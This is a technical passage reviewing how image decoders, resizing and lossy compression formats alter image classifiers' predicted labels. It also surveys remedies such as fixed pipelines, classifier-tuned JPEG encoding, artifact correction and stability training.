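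Resizing can make different pictures identical as well. Averaging the pixel values 100 and 140 gives 120, and so does averaging 120 and 120. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this to build pairs of visibly different pictures, with different correct answers, that became the same numbers after a model's own resizing, so no model using that resizing can tell them apart. Their method could build pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined, but most of these need exact picture sizes that ordinary photos rarely have.

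A commercial model runs on its company's servers, so users can't inspect the decoder or the resizing filter, and the company can change either without changing the model's name. Outsiders can still work out some of these details. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite work from 2026 that recovered preprocessing settings by sending a model pictures and studying its outputs.

### Why preprocessing differences go unnoticed

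Researchers regard decoding and resizing as routine and often don't describe them. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) makes this point about microscope images and recommends rerunning an evaluation with another reasonable version of each unstated step. It warns that the choice of version can change the results for individual classes while barely changing the overall result.

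People often choose a decoder for speed. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, timed 12 decoders for Python and found that the fastest were about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow on a mix of camera originals and social-media copies. They leave it to users to check that a decoder accepts their files and returns the right colours. One decoder rejected all 276 WhatsApp photos that had a particular flaw, while the other 11 accepted them. A program that silently skips unreadable files would therefore test a different set of photos with that decoder.

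Training and deployment also tend to use different software. A team may train a network with DALI on Nvidia chips, then run it on a Huawei chip with Huawei's own decoder. If accuracy drops, the team may suspect the network or the new photos before the decoder. *LoopQ* (2026) reports that the same robot-control model file scored 3.7 points differently in two programs. The way the programs generated random numbers accounted for about half of the gap. Differences in image preprocessing may explain some of the rest, though the evidence is weak.

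Losses of this size can match the accuracy gap between two published models. In *SysNoise*, EfficientNet-B1 is 1.30 points more accurate than the smaller B0, but the worst resizing method lowers B1's accuracy by 2.84 points. Comparing that lower result with B0's published accuracy would make the smaller network look better. If both networks received images resized this way, B1 would still be more accurate, because B0 loses 3.79 points.

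Stability is also separate from accuracy. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) ranked 49 network designs on ordinary ImageNet photos and on ImageNet-S. EfficientNet-B4 came first on ImageNet-S but wasn't in the top five on the ordinary photos.

### One fixed pipeline

If everyone uses the same decoder version, settings, metadata rules and resizing code, the classifier gets the same numbers from the same file every time. This can work across different machines. Beneš and colleagues found that libjpeg-turbo produced identical output on an AMD processor and an Apple M1, which use different instructions. Wang and colleagues store each ImageNet-S photo as an array of numbers after decoding and resizing, so nobody has to decode it again.

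For a benchmark or a service that runs on its own servers, differences in decoding and resizing are largely an ordinary software bug, not a weakness of classifiers. Feng and colleagues already recommend a standard JPEG quality or lossless files for tests of fine visual detail, and a benchmark could specify its decoder and resizer in the same way. Standardizing these steps is harder for an app that runs on thousands of phone models, because some hardware cannot run the library that prepared the training images. Developers can instead train the classifier on images from several decoders.

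Using a fixed pipeline makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. When Lin, Luo and colleagues made four vision-language models use the same layout for both versions of a picture, the share of answers that changed between right and wrong fell by 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 3.0, depending on the model and the layout.

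A fixed pipeline also does not remove differences between files, so two copies of a photo saved at different qualities can still get different labels.

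## File size against stable predictions

Even with a fixed decoder and resizer, only lossless storage guarantees that a photo keeps its label, and lossless files are large. Anyone who stores or sends many photos therefore has to decide how many changed labels a smaller file is worth. The useful guide would be a curve with file size on one axis and disagreement with the uncompressed photo's label on the other. For a photo x and a codec at setting q, let C_q(x) be the picture after compression and decoding. Each setting gives one point:

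size(q) = average size of the compressed files

disagreement(q) = share of photos for which label(C_q(x)) differs from label(x)

Lossless compression doesn't change a classifier's predictions. For each lossy codec, the share of labels that change can be plotted against file size, giving a separate curve for each classifier. At any file size, the codec with the lower curve for a given classifier preserves more of the original labels.

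Codec designers usually plot file size against visual quality, often measured as PSNR, while classifier researchers usually plot it against accuracy. Neither can replace a plot of file size against stable predictions. PSNR ignores the direction of an error, which matters to a classifier, and accuracy can stay level if compression corrects as many predictions as it makes wrong.

*Evaluation of Video Coding for Machines without Ground Truth* (Fischer, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network's predictions can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. Fischer and colleagues took 500 uncompressed street scenes, compressed them with VVC, the successor to HEVC, and gave them to DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel. At the highest-quality setting they tried, the typical pixel error should be about one brightness level or less. The overlap between the predicted and true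 regions was around 70%, almost the same as without compression, but the overlap with the network's own output for the uncompressed scenes fell from 100% to about 85%. These scores are averages over categories, so the drop doesn't mean that 15% of the pixels changed label. Fischer and colleagues suggest that an imperfect network is sensitive to small, noise-like differences.

Comparisons between codecs also depend on whether the score is accuracy or agreement with the network's output on uncompressed images. At high-quality settings, VVC needed 7.5% less data than HEVC for Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects, to reach the same accuracy, but 12.3% less to reach the same agreement. At lower-quality settings, the two scores gave nearly the same saving. So accuracy is least reliable as a substitute for agreement at high quality, where pictures look identical.

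### File sizes in the phone-photo experiment

Cidon and colleagues published average file sizes for their recompressed phone photos. The table compares each version with the largest file in the same test. The last column gives the possible range for the share of photos whose predictions changed between right and wrong.

| Version | Average size | Times smaller than the largest file | Changed between right and wrong |
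| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.05 MB | – | – |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.65 MB | 4.7 | 0.3% to 7.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.25 MB | 12 | 0.5% to 7.6% |
| PNG | 6.49 MB | – | – |
| JPEG, default | 1.54 MB | 4.2 | 0% to 9.66% |
| HEIF, default | 0.57 MB | 11 | 0.5% to 9.66% |
| WebP, default | 0.29 MB | 22 | 1.3% to 9.66% |

The ranges are wide because the paper reports only one instability figure for each set of versions. No pair of versions can be more unstable than its whole set, so the set's figure is the upper limit for each pair. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the lower limit. Saving at quality 50 instead of 100 could have changed the prediction for anywhere from one photo in 200 to one in 13, not counting changes from one wrong label to another. These data are therefore not enough to plot file size against stable predictions, or to show whether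 going from quality 85 to 50 reduces stability at all.

WebP files were 22 times smaller than PNG files, but much of that saving comes from WebP's default setting. JPEG files at quality 50 were smaller than default WebP files, and JPEG files at quality 85 were close in size to default HEIF files.

### Measuring the curve

The experiment would need little beyond what Cidon and colleagues already had. Researchers would convert each raw photo once, then save it at perhaps ten settings per codec, with the same colour resolution throughout. They would run every file through the same preprocessing and network, then record its size and whether its predicted label matches the uncompressed version's. They wouldn't need to know the correct labels. With 5,000 independent photos and 3% of labels changing, the standard error would be about 0.24 percentage points.

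Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made this kind of measurement on a large scale in *Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling*. They built a dataset of more than 27 million images at 37 levels of compression, using up to 72 classifiers and 98 object detectors. In a pilot test, they cut 10,000 objects out of COCO photos, compressed them with HEVC at 20 settings, and recorded whether each of 12 classifiers still gave the same label as it had for the uncompressed image. The settings that left the label unchanged differed between classifiers, and tuning the encoder for one could make another perform worse. A curve measured on one network therefore may not hold for another.

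The pilot covered HEVC settings from 32 to 51, because lighter compression usually barely affects networks. But viewers in KonJND-1k typically began to notice HEVC-based compression at around 30. The pilot therefore covered mostly visible damage and left out most of the settings at which pictures still look identical.

An average curve also hides large differences between photos. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) relates the fewest bits needed to preserve a photo's label to the photo's distance from the nearest point where the label changes. The paper compresses photos by rounding values, which is simpler than JPEG, but the principle carries over. A single quality setting therefore wastes space on photos far from a label change and may change the labels of photos close to one.

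### Compression tuned for classifiers

JPEG lets an encoder choose its own quantisation tables, and any ordinary decoder can read the result. An encoder can therefore use more precision for the patterns that a classifier uses and less for the rest. Five methods do this or something similar.

*DeepN-JPEG* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues that networks can depend on fine patterns that JPEG discards because people barely see them. In its example, removing the six highest frequencies from a photo changed the label from "junco" to "robin", with almost no visible difference. The winning labels had probabilities of only 19% and 16%, so the two may well have been nearly tied.

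One compression method measures how much each of JPEG's 64 frequency coefficients varies across a sample of ImageNet photos. It gives small quantization steps to coefficients that vary a lot and large steps to those that vary little. With the published settings, a coefficient with a standard deviation of 10 gets a step of about 158, one with 40 gets a step of 40, and one with 80 gets the minimum step of 5. The resulting files were about 3.5 times smaller than JPEGs at quality 100, with roughly the same accuracy on five networks.

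Using quality 100 as the baseline makes file-size savings look large. The phone photos became 4.7 times smaller when saved at quality 85 instead of 100, though large photos don't compress at the same rate as ImageNet's. Liu and colleagues report that, on their data, classifiers lose accuracy when ordinary JPEG is compressed to the same file size, so some of the advantage is real.

Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020), in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff*, let an optimiser find the tables. It minimises

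c_r × (file size) + c_d × (pixel error) + c_c × (classification error)

where the three weights set the priorities. The team replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation and estimated the file size with a small network whose estimates closely followed the real sizes.

The paper's two main results come from different weight settings. Tables optimised without the classifier (c_c = 0) reduced file size by 25% at equal PSNR, while tables optimised without pixel error (c_d = 0) raised accuracy by up to 0.7% at equal file size. Tables optimised for MobileNetV3 also helped two ResNets, so at least some of the benefit isn't specific to one network. The team shrank the pictures to 299 by 299 pixels before compressing them, which is a harsher test than compressing full-size photos.

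Deep Selector-JPEG, by Amer, Shaterian and Yang (2023), keeps the standard tables and chooses a quality number for each photo. For each quality from 10 to 90, a small network predicts whether that setting is acceptable, and the encoder uses the lowest setting predicted to be acceptable. In training, a setting is acceptable if the true label ranks at least as high as it did for the original photo. The selector doesn't need true labels after training. A separate rule excludes settings that too often fall below a chosen level of visual similarity.

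Across ten classifiers, the gain over ordinary JPEG grew from about 0.2% when files were 3.5 times smaller than the originals to about 1% when they were 10 times smaller. The published curves show top-5 accuracy, which counts a photo as correct if the true label is among the classifier's five highest-ranked labels. When a stricter limit on visual damage kept the pictures closer to their originals, the gain shrank to at most 0.1%.

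Ye (2025), in *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report*, changes how the encoder measures error. Ordinary encoders add up the squared errors in the coefficients. Ye's method gives extra weight to the coefficients that matter to the classifier:

error = Σ (1 + λ S_i) × (original coefficient − stored coefficient)²

The sensitivity S_i is an average of the squared gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to coefficient i, computed in advance from 10,000 training photos. With λ = 0, the error measure is the ordinary squared error. The encoder adjusts the quantization table, the stored numbers and the entropy coding in turn, and may store a number other than the nearest one if that saves enough bits.

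On AlexNet, the method raised accuracy by 0.81% at 0.61 bits per pixel, or kept the same accuracy in files up to 9.6 times smaller. Accuracy barely changes with file size, so even a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large reduction in file size at the same accuracy. The tests used only AlexNet and VGG-16, from 2012 and 2014, on two subsets of ImageNet. The most interesting result may be that the control with λ = 0 usually gave lower accuracy than ordinary JPEG, which shows that reducing pixel error more efficiently doesn't necessarily help a classifier.

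Qi, Chamain and Ding (2023) trained the tables and the classifier together in *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification*. On ImageNet, this raised top-5 accuracy by up to 3.7% for files below 11 KB but made little difference for larger files. Deep Selector-JPEG also helped mostly under strong compression.

### Whether equal accuracy means the same labels

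None of these methods has a published figure for how many labels it changes, and labels can change even when accuracy stays the same, as the phone photos showed.

Some label changes should be expected because neither training target rules them out. Deep Selector-JPEG's rule requires an acceptable copy to get the right label if the original photo does. If the original gets a wrong label, the copy may get the right one or a different wrong one, so even a perfect selector would change some labels. Ye's error measure is closer to a stability target because it limits changes in the loss in both directions. But the loss depends only on the probability of the true class. If that probability stays at 0.10 while two wrong classes swap places at the top, the label changes with no change in the loss.

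An encoder could aim for stability by using the label the classifier gives the uncompressed photo as its target, instead of the true label. Training then penalises only the differences that compression causes, not mistakes the classifier was already making. *On Annotation-free Optimization of Video Coding for Machines* (2024) does this with neural-network codecs for object outlining and pixel labelling. Luo and colleagues' formula would allow the same change, since it already contains a term for the label.

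### The claim that compression improves classification

Yang, Amer and Jiang (2021) make the strongest case for compression in *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification*. They made ten JPEG copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, at qualities from 100 down to 10. A selector then chose between the original and its ten copies, picking the version in which the true label ranked highest and, in a tie, the one with the lowest quality. With the networks unchanged, Inception V3's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 83.4% and ResNet-50 V2's from 75.6% to 81.0%, while the chosen files were about one-eighth the size of the originals.

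One of the photos shows a brambling, a kind of finch. Inception V3 ranked "junco" first for the original and gave the correct label a probability of 37%. At quality 10, it ranked the correct label first, with 72%. Yang and colleagues looked at the outputs of the network's early layers and found that compression had removed much of the background, so the bird stood out more. This plausibly explains why compression helped with this photo.

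But the selector needs the correct label to choose a version, so it can't work on a photo whose label is unknown. Yang and colleagues describe using it for a secure event, where the organiser could store each guest's photo on a chip in the version that the face-recognition system identifies best.

Inception V3 labels 83.4% of the photos correctly in at least one of eleven versions, a figure best read as a measure of instability. Amer and colleagues report that saving every photo at quality 10 lowers classifiers' accuracy by about 8 to 10%, so at most about 70% of the photos can be right in all eleven versions. At least about 13% must then be right in some versions and wrong in others. A selector with the same knowledge that aimed for wrong labels could push accuracy below 70%. Some of the eleven versions are visibly damaged, so the 13% does not estimate how often predictions change between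 pictures that look identical.

Yang and colleagues also built a version that doesn't need the true label. It runs all eleven copies through the same network and combines the results in a final layer. After partial retraining, this version raised accuracy by about 0.4 points but used roughly eleven times as much computation. They don't report a control that uses eleven slightly shifted or cropped copies, so the gain may come more from averaging several views than from JPEG.

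The paper's most useful result for stability is a selector called Top 1 Keeper, which picks the lowest quality at which the network gives the same label as for the original. It needs neither the true label nor retraining, and it made files 8.8 times smaller on average without changing any predicted labels. However, the encoder must first run the classifier on the different versions, and the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for that classifier with that preprocessing. Many of the chosen copies probably look bad, because the selector can go down to quality 10. Top-5 accuracy also fell by up to 1.5 points, so some lower-ranked predictions changed.

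#### Putting JPEG inside the network

In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2025), Salamah, Zheng and colleagues put a JPEG-like layer at the front of a classifier and trained its 128 quantisation steps along with the network. Standard JPEG rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its step. This layer instead takes a weighted average of the multiples, with most of the weight on the nearest, so that training can adjust the steps.

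| Dataset | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Flowers | 11.6 to 20.9 |
| Pets | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| Dogs | 1.9 to 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The largest gain was on Flowers, where a DenseNet-121 improved from 51.3% to 72.2%. These networks were trained from scratch on a small dataset, which left a lot of room for improvement. Networks pretrained on ImageNet normally score far above both figures. On ImageNet, where training photos are plentiful, the gain nearly vanished.

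The method doesn't make files smaller, since the layer works on the picture after decoding. It requires retraining and improves accuracy. The networks also resisted adversarial attacks better, but Salamah and colleagues didn't test whether two saved versions of one photo get the same label more often. The layer could make matching labels more or less likely. Its output is almost flat near a multiple of the step, which shrinks small differences between two files, but rises steeply halfway between two multiples, which enlarges them.

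#### Training on smaller files

Nayak and Friedland, in *Deep Layers Beware*, tested JPEG as a way to save storage at Amazon. They compressed six datasets and fine-tuned a pretrained EfficientNet-B0 on each, with and without compression:

| Dataset | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Pets | 14% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
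| SUN397 (scenes) | 22% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 22% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 33% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34% | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

The only gain, on DTD, was about three of the 1,128 test photos. The heavy losses on CIFAR may be due to its image size of 32 by 32 pixels, which is only 16 JPEG blocks. Compression also didn't speed up training or help with noisy pictures. The study is good evidence that compression can be nearly harmless for accuracy when the classifier has trained on compressed photos. It provides little evidence about stability, because two separately trained networks would disagree on some photos even if the files were identical.

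So the claim holds for accuracy only in limited cases, mainly when the selector has the correct label or when a network is trained from scratch on few photos. Top 1 Keeper is the only one of these methods designed to preserve the classifier's original label, whether that label is right or wrong.

### Choosing for an archive, a phone app and a benchmark

A million phone photos stored as quality-100 JPEGs, averaging 3.05 MB each, would take up 3.05 TB. Resaving them at quality 85 would free about 2.4 TB, but if the archive resembled the phone-photo experiment, the classifier's predictions for up to 76,000 photos could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Converting the files losslessly to JPEG XL would free only about 0.6 TB, but no predicted label would change as long as the software restores the original JPEG before classifying it.

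If the archive will reclassify its photos with every new model and compare the results, the lossless conversion is the better choice. If it needs labels only once, it can classify the originals, store the labels beside the photos and then resave at quality 85. Top 1 Keeper suits the archive poorly because a future classifier's predictions may differ from those of the classifier used to choose the files.

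For a phone app that sends photos to a server, upload time matters more than storage. At 5 megabits per second, a 3.05 MB file takes about 4.9 seconds, a 0.65 MB file 1.0 second and a 0.25 MB file 0.4 seconds. Quality 85 is a reasonable choice if the server has to keep the full photo. Lowering the quality to 50 would save another 0.6 seconds, but the number of labels that would change is unknown.

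If the server only needs to classify the photo, the app may be able to avoid the trade-off by shrinking and cropping the photo on the phone and sending the result as a PNG. A network with an input of 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 values, which take up 0.15 MB at one byte each before compression. The PNG would be smaller than the full photo at JPEG quality 50 and would add no compression error, but the phone would have to use the same decoder and resizing code as the server. This approach fails for models with large inputs, because twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels take up 7.2 MB before compression.

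Benchmarks have the least reason to compress their images. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's validation set takes up 6.7 GB as JPEGs. Stored as preprocessed 224 by 224 inputs, the same 50,000 photos would take up 7.5 GB uncompressed, and less as PNGs. Models with other input sizes need the full pictures, so the organisers should also distribute the original files unchanged and name the decoder and resizer to use. If they want to test compression, they can publish lossy copies as a separate set and report each model's disagreement rate along with its accuracy.

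## Ways to make predictions stable

To keep labels stable across lossy copies of a photo, a team can make the copies more alike before they reach the network or train the network to give matching outputs for them. It can also remove compression traces from the network's features, which are the numbers its deeper layers compute for a picture, or change the rule that turns scores into a label. Most published tests of these methods measure accuracy. The few that count changed labels mostly compare phones rather than file formats.

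### Making the inputs more alike

Using the same encoder, decoder and resizer everywhere removes the differences that software adds, and lossless storage adds no new ones. Neither step can undo differences between photos that users saved in different ways before uploading them. Resaving every upload at one quality doesn't undo them either, because the result still depends on the earlier save.

To try to remove the differences at the source, Cidon and colleagues had the iPhone and the Samsung save each photo as both a JPEG and a raw file, then converted all the raw files to PNG with ImageMagick. Instability between the phones fell in every class, but only by 11.5% on average, and accuracy barely changed. This appears to be a relative reduction, so an instability of 15% would fall to about 13.3%.

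This gain is small for a method that replaces both the phones' image processing and their compression. Cidon and colleagues suspect that phones already process the sensor's data before saving it as "raw". The phones also still differed in their lenses, sensors and positions on the mount.

If two independent causes of instability typically shift the margin by a and b, together they shift it by √(a² + b²), which is less than a + b. Suppose, using invented numbers, that processing and compression contribute 0.3 and everything else contributes 0.6. The total is 0.67, and removing the first cause lowers it to 0.6, so only about 11% fewer labels change. A remedy for format alone may therefore do little when the photos also differ in other ways. If two copies of one photo differ only in the file, the same remedy could remove nearly all the changes.

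### Correcting JPEG artifacts before the classifier

A correction network takes a decoded JPEG and estimates what the original picture looked like. Older ones needed a separate version for each quality number, which a JPEG file doesn't contain, so Ehrlich and colleagues used a newer network that handles every quality. They tested it as published, then retrained it for particular classifiers by minimising

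Σ | z(x) − z( A( JPEG(x) ) ) |

where x is the uncompressed picture, A is the correction network and z gives the classifier's raw scores. The classifier itself stays fixed. This training needs no correct labels, and it penalises any change in the scores, whether or not the original label was right. That makes it close to a direct target for stability, but Ehrlich and colleagues measured only accuracy. For ResNet-50, which scored 75.31% on the uncompressed photos, the results were (in %):

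| Remedy | Quality 10 | Quality 50 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.43 | 74.43 | 75.09 | 75.34 |
| Correction network as published | 66.90 | 74.93 | 75.42 | 75.30 |
| Correction network retrained for the classifier | 70.48 | 74.94 | 74.98 | 74.89 |
| Classifier retrained on JPEGs | 73.18 | 76.36 | 76.52 | 76.55 |

At quality 10, the retrained correction network raised the accuracy of all nine classifiers by 3.8 to 8.2 points. At quality 90, it lowered the accuracy of eight of them by up to 0.5 points. EfficientNet B3 had lost the most accuracy at quality 80, 0.61 points, and the network restored 0.43 of those points. High-quality JPEGs had barely reduced the accuracy of most of the others, so the network had little to restore.

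Correction also slows classification because every photo has to pass through a second network, but one correction network can serve several classifiers. At quality 10, ResNet-101 scored 71.80% with a correction network trained for ResNet-18 and 72.99% with its own.

Ehrlich and colleagues suggest skipping the correction for uncompressed pictures, which software can recognise by file type. This would protect accuracy but could make labels less stable. A PNG made from a JPEG has the same pixels, but if the software corrects only the JPEG, the network receives different pixels for the two files and may label them differently.

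Correction can also erase patterns that a network relies on. One of the two detectors of generated images was almost perfect at JPEG quality 90, but it did no better than guessing when either version of the correction network processed the images first.

### Training the network to give matching outputs

Retraining the classifier on compressed photos avoids the second network. In the table above, it gave ResNet-50 the highest accuracy at every quality. But the retrained ResNet-50 was also more accurate at quality 90 than the original was on uncompressed photos, so some of the gain probably came from the extra training itself. Retraining lowered EfficientNet B3's accuracy at quality 90 by 0.9 points. This training also rewards only the correct label on each compressed copy and does not directly reward giving two copies the same label.

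Stability training adds that second goal. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, proposed the loss

L = L₀(x) + α L_s(x, x′)

where x is a training picture and x′ a slightly altered copy. L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, and L_s grows as the network's outputs for x and x′ move apart. The weight α balances the two. If it is far too large, training can end with a network that gives every picture the same output, which is perfectly stable and useless.

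L_s comes in two forms. One compares the predicted probabilities, and the other compares the features f just before the final layer:

L_s = Σ P(k | x) log( P(k | x) / P(k | x′) )

L_s = ‖ f(x) − f(x′) ‖

The first is the relative entropy, summed over all categories k, which Cidon and colleagues use. Zheng and colleagues leave out the P(k | x) inside the logarithm, which gives the cross-entropy and also rewards confident predictions.

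Neither form measures whether the label changes. Suppose recompression lowers the probability of "purse" from 0.36 to 0.34 and raises that of "backpack" from 0.34 to 0.36. The label changes, but the relative entropy is only 0.001. If another photo's top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while its second rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the label stays the same, but the relative entropy is 0.051, about 45 times as large. Training therefore puts most weight on large shifts in probability, and it prevents label changes only to the extent that it also reduces the small shifts.

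Zheng and colleagues made x′ by adding random noise to the pixels, and they calculated L₀ only on the clean image. When they instead used noisy copies as ordinary training examples in an image-ranking task, the network's score fell from 7,312 to 6,300. To save computation, they first trained the network without L_s, then added it and adjusted only the final layers.

On ImageNet, stability training raised an Inception network's accuracy from 75.1% to 75.7% at JPEG quality 50 and from 61.1% to 67.9% at quality 10. It made almost no difference on the original files or at the highest JPEG quality. Zheng and colleagues tested stability more directly with a companion network for finding similar pictures. They paired 650,000 pictures from Google Image Search with copies saved at quality 50. Stability training raised the share of pairs whose features lay within a distance of 0.1 from 76% to 86%.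 So training with plain noise made the features more stable under JPEG compression, although the test didn't involve labels.

### Stability training in the phone study

Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on Samsung photos with both forms of L_s and several kinds of altered copy. They then measured instability between Samsung and iPhone photos of the same pictures:

| Altered copy x′ used in training | Feature distance | Relative entropy |
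| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Random noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Random changes in hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| One of ten iPhone photos of the same class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| The iPhone photo of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The two baselines differ because the feature-distance version of the network has an extra layer. The best result with paired photos reduced instability by 46% from its own baseline, and the best result with simulated distortions reduced it by 32% from its own. Paired photos require someone to photograph everything with both phones, so simulated distortions, which need no new photos, are more practical for an app that has to run on thousands of phone models. Stability training also raised accuracy slightly.

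The paper's abstract reports a 75% reduction but does not state the baseline. An instability of 3.91% is 75% below about 15.6%, which is within the network's 14 to 17% range across five phones before any fine-tuning. If that is the baseline, the 75% combines the effects of stability training, ordinary fine-tuning and testing with two phones instead of five. Using fewer phones can only lower instability, so 46% is the fairer figure for stability training alone.

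Even the 46% reduction is based on few photos. All the percentages in the table are within 0.01 points of a multiple of 1/332, which suggests a test of 332 pairs. The number of unstable pairs would then have fallen from 24 to 13. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance if those 13 were all among the original 24, but if they were 13 different pairs, it falls just short of significance at the 5% level under McNemar's test. The gap between 3.91% and 4.22% would be a single pair, so the ranking of the methods means little.

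The test varied the phone as well as the format. JPEG quality was one of five properties in the simulated distortions, and the paper has no separate result for it. To measure the effect on formats, researchers could set x′ to the same photo saved at a random quality or in a random format, then test on new photos saved in several ways. This would require little change to the code.

*Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) shows that paired training can help against JPEG compression. Its detector uses features from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. Paired training raised the detector's accuracy on compressed, blurred or resized pictures from 64.0% to 73.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly, from 86.2% to 85.3%. Accuracy on JPEG pictures improved the most, by 15.7 to 17.9 points. The gain would probably be much smaller for an ordinary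 object classifier, because object classifiers depend far less on fine patterns than detectors of generated pictures do.

### Training with several decoders and resizers

When the software varies but the file doesn't, developers can train the network on every variant. In this method, which *SysNoise* calls mix training, each training step uses a randomly chosen decoder or resizing method. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 76.53% accuracy with Pillow, 76.52% with OpenCV and 76.41% with FFmpeg. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the three decoders was 0.07 points, compared with 0.65 for the network trained only with Pillow and 0.36 for the one trained only with FFmpeg.

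Training with Pillow's bilinear filter alone gave a spread of 2.02 points, while training with a mix of six resizing methods reduced it to 0.27. When tested with Pillow's bilinear filter, the network trained on the mix scored only 0.42 points lower than the one trained with that filter alone.

These tests used the same decoders and filters as the training, so they don't show how the network would perform with unfamiliar ones. Similar accuracy across decoders and filters also doesn't prove that the network gives each image the same label every time.

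Two remedies designed for other problems did badly in *SysNoise*. The first is adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it. In one comparison, it reduced the spread from 1.07 to 0.42 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 19.2%. In a broader test, it increased the accuracy loss for 80% of the kinds of software difference examined.

The second is test-time adaptation, which keeps adjusting the network while it is in use. *SysNoise* tested a method called TENT, which makes predictions on incoming pictures more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's average loss grew from 0.98 to 4.81 points for a change of decoder and from 0.75 to 4.67 for a change of resizing method. *SysNoise* suggests that differences between decoders are too small for the method to correct. Only the plain vision transformers improved, and only for the colour conversion. Test-time adaptation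 can also give the same file different labels at different times, because the network changes as pictures come in.

### Removing compression traces from the features

Stojnić and colleagues tested two ways to make a network less sensitive to the compression traces it learns in training. The first is to alter the training photos more strongly by randomly changing their colours, converting them to greyscale and blurring them. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to traces of JPEG compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to traces of the camera. Using all three reduced its sensitivity to both kinds.

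The second works after training and leaves the original network alone. It adds one linear layer, which replaces the features with weighted sums of them, and trains it against a classifier that tries to identify each photo's JPEG setting. The two take turns:

1. The classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
2. The layer learns to make the classifier's answers as uncertain as possible. It also pushes apart photos that share a JPEG setting and keeps each photo's features close to their original values.

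The team repeats this ten times. The training requires photos saved at known JPEG settings, which anyone can make by recompressing a collection.

For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the remedies had these effects (distraction, the accuracy gap between the most helpful and most harmful arrangements, is in percentage points):

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Accuracy | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
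| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Stronger changes in training | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and the camera on predictions. This suggests that a network stores these traces in partly overlapping ways, and that a team doesn't have to list every kind of processing in advance. None of the remedies removed the JPEG trace completely, as the setting could still be identified more often than the 17% expected from guessing.

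For this network, the remedies don't seem worthwhile if stable labels are the only goal. Together they lower accuracy on ordinary photos by 1.7 points and nearly remove a JPEG effect of 2.7 points, but ordinary resaving produces only part of that effect. The remedies make more sense for large pretrained encoders such as CLIP, which carry stronger traces. With the linear layer, their accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and many of them also did better on sketches, artworks and corrupted photos. DINOv2, which already had weak traces, sometimes did worse.

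Stojnić and colleagues didn't count how many labels change when someone resaves a photo. Removing traces should help with changes that consistently favour certain classes, but it can't widen a margin that is small for other reasons. It would also be the wrong remedy for detecting generated pictures, because networks with stronger traces were better at that task in the same study.

### Changing the decision rule

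A team that can't retrain the network can still change how the program uses its scores. The simplest option is to show several labels. When Cidon and colleagues counted a photo as correct if the right label was among the top three, accuracy and instability both improved by about 30%, though their test compared phones rather than file formats. Some instability remains because the result now depends on which labels rank third and fourth, instead of first and second. If "purse" is third for the JPEG and fourth for the WebP, the photo is still unstable. Three suggestions may suit a photo search, but a program that files each product in one category needs a single label.

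Another option is to save the photo again at several qualities, classify every copy and average the scores. None of the studies described here has tested whether this makes predictions more stable. Kalita and Singh averaged predictions over mirrored and slightly shifted copies. This made confidence a better guide to whether a label was correct, raising its score from 0.920 to 0.939 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They didn't test whether the averaged labels were more stable.

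The margin argument only weakly supports averaging the network's scores over re-encoded copies of an image. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size, so four copies made separately from the raw photo should give a more stable label. But a service that receives a JPEG can only re-encode that JPEG, so every copy inherits its errors, while copies of the WebP version inherit different ones. Averaging reduces the errors added by re-encoding but doesn't remove the original difference between the two files. It may still help if the network's scores vary sharply between nearly identical images, because the average would vary less. Each extra copy requires another pass through the network.

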